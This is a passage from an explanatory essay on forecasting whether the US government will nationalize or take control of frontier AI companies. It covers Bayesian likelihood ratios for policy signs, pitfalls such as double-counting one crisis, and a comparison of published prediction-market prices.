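The stake hardly changes the estimate, but the order raises it almost fivefold. The same calculation for the other explanations gives about 45% for industrial policy, 29% for bargaining and 3% for regulation. Industrial policy is still about twice as probable as a takeover, which is easy to miss if one asks only whether the order is consistent with a takeover.

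The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting probability | After the stake | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 4% | 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 12% | 44% |

Two people can agree about both signs and still end up at 7% and 44% because they started with different estimates of how likely a takeover was. Arguing about the order won't resolve that difference. The American government has rarely taken over profitable companies that were doing what it wanted, which supports a low starting estimate. Someone who expects AGI within a few years, and expects officials to notice, has a reason to start higher.

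Heuer also recommends checking how far a conclusion depends on a few critical items. In this forecast, the critical item is the order. Changing its ratio from 6 to 4 would give an estimate of 17%, and changing it to 10 would give 33%. If the computing were for missile design, a ratio of 1.2 would be more suitable, and the estimate would be 6%. Finding out who will use the computing would therefore improve the forecast more than any further work on the stake.

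### Counting one crisis twice

Suppose that a month after the order, the president asks Congress for a very large budget for government AI work. Considered alone, such a request might have a ratio of 4, because it would be four times as probable if a takeover were coming. Multiplying again gives:

0.30 × 4 = 1.2, and 1.2 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 55%

That would be right only if the request were separate news. If the same crisis led to both, most of what the request could reveal was already known from the order. The ratio should then come from a narrower question: given the crisis and the order, how much more probable is the request if a takeover is coming? A government that has just diverted computing to its own work will probably ask for money to use it, whatever its long-term aim. If the chance is 65% with a takeover coming and 50% without one, the ratio is 1.3:

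0.30 × 1.3 = 0.39, and 0.39 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 28%

Treating the two events as independent would almost double the estimate. This mistake is easy to make because a single crisis can produce several signs. In the two weeks after February 24, 2026, Hegseth's ultimatum, Trump's directive to agencies, the supply-chain designation and Anthropic's lawsuits all came out of one dispute. A forecaster who gave each of the four a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would have multiplied the odds by about 5, even though the government had less access to Anthropic's models at the end of the two weeks than at the start.

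The sequence in which events arrive shouldn't affect the total. The allocation order and the budget request together are worth 6 × 1.3, or 7.8. If the request had come first and counted for its full 4, the allocation order would have been worth only about 2. A forecaster who isn't sure how to divide the total between the events can estimate one ratio for the whole episode.

### What each sign is worth

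The ranges below are judgments, and each assumes that the sign arrives alone.

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | What would confirm it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, essay or report calling for nationalization | 1–1.05 | Money or a contract that follows from it | Budget documents |
| Non-voting or passive stake | 0.9–1.3 | Signed terms on votes and vetoes | Securities filings |
| Golden share with a veto over releases | 1.5–3 | An amended company charter | Securities filings |
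| Duty to report training runs | 1–1.2 | A final rule | Federal Register |
| Licensing law with published criteria and appeals | 0.8–1.1 | A signed law | Congressional records |
| Export controls on one model | 1.1–2 | The government's letter and its terms for lifting them | Company statements, court dockets |
| Release blocked to win an unrelated dispute | 3–6 | A document or testimony that links the two | Court dockets, congressional hearings |
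| Order to retrain a model or drop its limits | 2–4 | The order itself | Court dockets, securities filings |
| Computing allocated to weapons production | 1–1.3 | A list of who receives it | Federal Register, chipmakers' filings |
| Computing allocated to government AI work | 4–10 | A named project and canceled deliveries to companies | Federal Register, cloud companies' filings |
| Instruction to train a frontier model | 4–8 | An executive order or a new Genesis Mission challenge | Federal Register, Department of Energy |
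| Request for $10 billion or more for one frontier program | 3–6 | An appropriation | Budget documents, spending bills |
| State custody of unreleased weights, with power to train them further | 5–15 | A contract or court record | Court dockets, securities filings |
| Law letting the president take possession of AI facilities | 5–15 | A signed law | Congressional records |

The last two signs have the highest ranges because the rival explanations account for them poorly. Officials can test a model without having the right to continue its training, and a regulator doesn't need to possess a data center. Ratios much above 15 would be hard to defend, because governments sometimes acquire drastic powers and then don't use them. A ratio of 15 would raise a 4% estimate only to about 38%, so no single sign in the table should convince someone who started at 4% that a takeover is more likely than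 not.

False-alarm rates from past takeovers can't simply replace these ratios, because a likelihood ratio also depends on how often the sign appears when no takeover is coming, and histories of nationalization leave out most of those cases.

Each type of record has gaps. The Federal Register publishes executive orders and agency rules, but the June export controls came in a letter to one company. OpenAI is unlisted, so outsiders may first learn of a change there from the securities filings of a partner such as Microsoft. Court dockets are often the best source on government compulsion, but only if somebody sues. Manifold lists much the same records as evidence for its question on nationalizing AI companies. Until one of these records confirms a press report, the forecaster should give the report a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

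### How tracking goes wrong

Public calls for nationalization are so easy to collect that they can outweigh all the other signs. The August essay on Schneier on Security, which Nathan Sanders co-wrote, first appeared in The Guardian, so anyone tallying web pages would have counted it twice. If a forecaster gave 30 such items a likelihood ratio of just 1.05 each, a 4% estimate would rise to 15% even if the government had done nothing.

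A reversal needs its own entry. Someone who gave the June export controls a ratio of 1.5 would have raised their estimate from 4% to about 6%, and might have left it there after the government withdrew the controls. The estimate should fall after the withdrawal, but not all the way to 4%, because officials had used a power that few people knew they claimed. A ratio of about 1.15 for the whole episode, which gives 4.6%, is more sensible.

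The reason for a reversal also affects how much it should lower the estimate. Accrue's *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* lists three ways the Pentagon's designation could end: a reversal by the executive, a reversal by an agency, or a final court ruling. Officials who withdraw an order after getting what they wanted can issue it again. A court ruling that they lacked the authority prevents them from reissuing it under that authority unless Congress changes the law, so it should lower the estimate more than a withdrawal would.

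First reactions to news are often too strong. In a market described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Anthropic's expected value at its stock market listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the designation, then recovered within a day or two. One explanation the post offers is that Anthropic seemed likely to win on appeal. The company later won one of its two cases and lost the other, so the traders may have underestimated the legal risk, but they were right that the designation would do little damage to the company's value. Someone tracking these signs with no urgent decision to make can wait a few days before recording a large change.

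A year without strong signs is also evidence, though people rarely record it. Suppose the chance of seeing at least one strong sign in a given year is 30% if a takeover is coming and 5% if it isn't. A year without one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers a 4% estimate of the chance of a takeover to about 3%. Secrecy weakens the effect. If the government could hide half of those signs, the 30% would fall to 15%, and a quiet year would lower the estimate only to 3.6%.

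The failure to foresee India's nuclear tests in 1998 shows why that adjustment is needed. US intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer argues that they should also have considered the possibility that India was planning tests and hiding the preparations. He advises anyone about to write "there is no evidence" to ask whether the evidence would be visible if the explanation were true. An order that rations chips would probably leave visible evidence, but a classified agreement on model weights might not.

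Redefining the outcome after a forecast can make even a careful record unreliable. If Congress required licenses for all large training runs in 2028, people who had forecast a takeover would be tempted to count that as one, and people who had dismissed the idea might narrow their definition after a real seizure to exclude it. Heuer recommends naming in advance the events that would change one's mind, because they are then harder to explain away. The forecaster should date each estimate and keep the original wording. If a question turns out to be badly designed, the forecaster should write a new one but still score the old one.

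A forecast that ends in 2030 also takes too long to provide much feedback. Shorter-term questions can provide it sooner, such as whether the Super Intelligence Force will recommend a federal training program by March 2027. If someone gives ten such events a 30% chance each and eight of them happen, the larger forecast probably needs revising.

### Published forecasts

Readers can check their own estimate against public forecasts if the questions match. Kalshi, where people bet real money, has a market on whether the US government will take control of an AI company or project. PredictMarketCap (2026) and Octagon AI list its terms and prices. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* gives a Manifold price from June 2026, and Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* covers Anthropic alone. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies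 be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) includes figures for frontier companies as a group.

| Wording | Forecast and date | Participation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "taken operational control of any private AI company or project before Jan 1, 2030" | 37%, March 18, 2026; 40%, June 2026 | 419 contracts by June | PredictMarketCap, Octagon AI |
| "Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?" | 42%, January 2025; 65%, June 19, 2026 | 39 people by June 2026 | Manifold, CoinRithm |
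| "Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?" | Any company: 40% hard, 75% soft, November 2025 | 2 people | Metaculus |
| "Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies before 2030?" | 23%, April 2026 | 23 people | Manifold |
| "Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?" | 14%, April 2026 | 4 people | Manifold |
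| "America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029" | 23%, September 2025 | 9 people | Manifold |

These figures are far above the 4% in the worked example, mainly because less has to happen for a "yes". On Kalshi, control of one small company would apparently be enough, with no 90-day minimum. If one in ten "yes" outcomes on Kalshi also met the stricter standard for full state control, the market's 40% would correspond to 4%. The one in ten is a guess, and it ignores two smaller differences: Kalshi's market closes a year earlier, and it might not count a government project that overtook the companies without controlling any of them.

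Manifold's definition of soft nationalization is even easier to satisfy. The government needs to meet one condition in each of any two of three categories: management, operations and finance. Federal licensing of large training runs and compulsory profit-sharing would together be enough, even though officials still couldn't tell the companies what to do. The definition mentions only OpenAI, but the page applies it to every company on its list. Only nine people had traded on that page by September 2025.

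So few people took part in these markets that small price movements mean little. The Kalshi price fell nine points on April 16 and rose nine points on April 18, and Octagon AI found no explanation for either. The rise from 42% to 65% on the question about a top laboratory is more interesting because it multiplied the odds by about 2.6 over 17 months. That is a reasonable ratio for all the news of that period combined, which included the Pentagon dispute. But the June price of 65% dates from the week after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and it may have been an overreaction like the one that followed the supply-chain designation.

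The markets did better on a narrower question. In March 2026, Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) put the chance that the government would use the Defense Production Act to compel the company by July 1 at 13%. A separate Manifold market on the dispute put the chance that the Pentagon would invoke the act at 9% on March 7 and 6% on June 17. Hegseth never issued the order. One correct forecast doesn't prove much, but traders thought a very public threat was unlikely to be carried out, and they lowered their estimate as the months passed without an order.

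The prices in the table date from June 2026 or earlier, so they predate the end of the export controls, the White House accord, Anthropic's stock market listing and the November elections. Anyone who starts from one of these prices should look up the current one, adjust it for any difference between the market's question and their own, and then update only on later news, because traders have already accounted for the rest.
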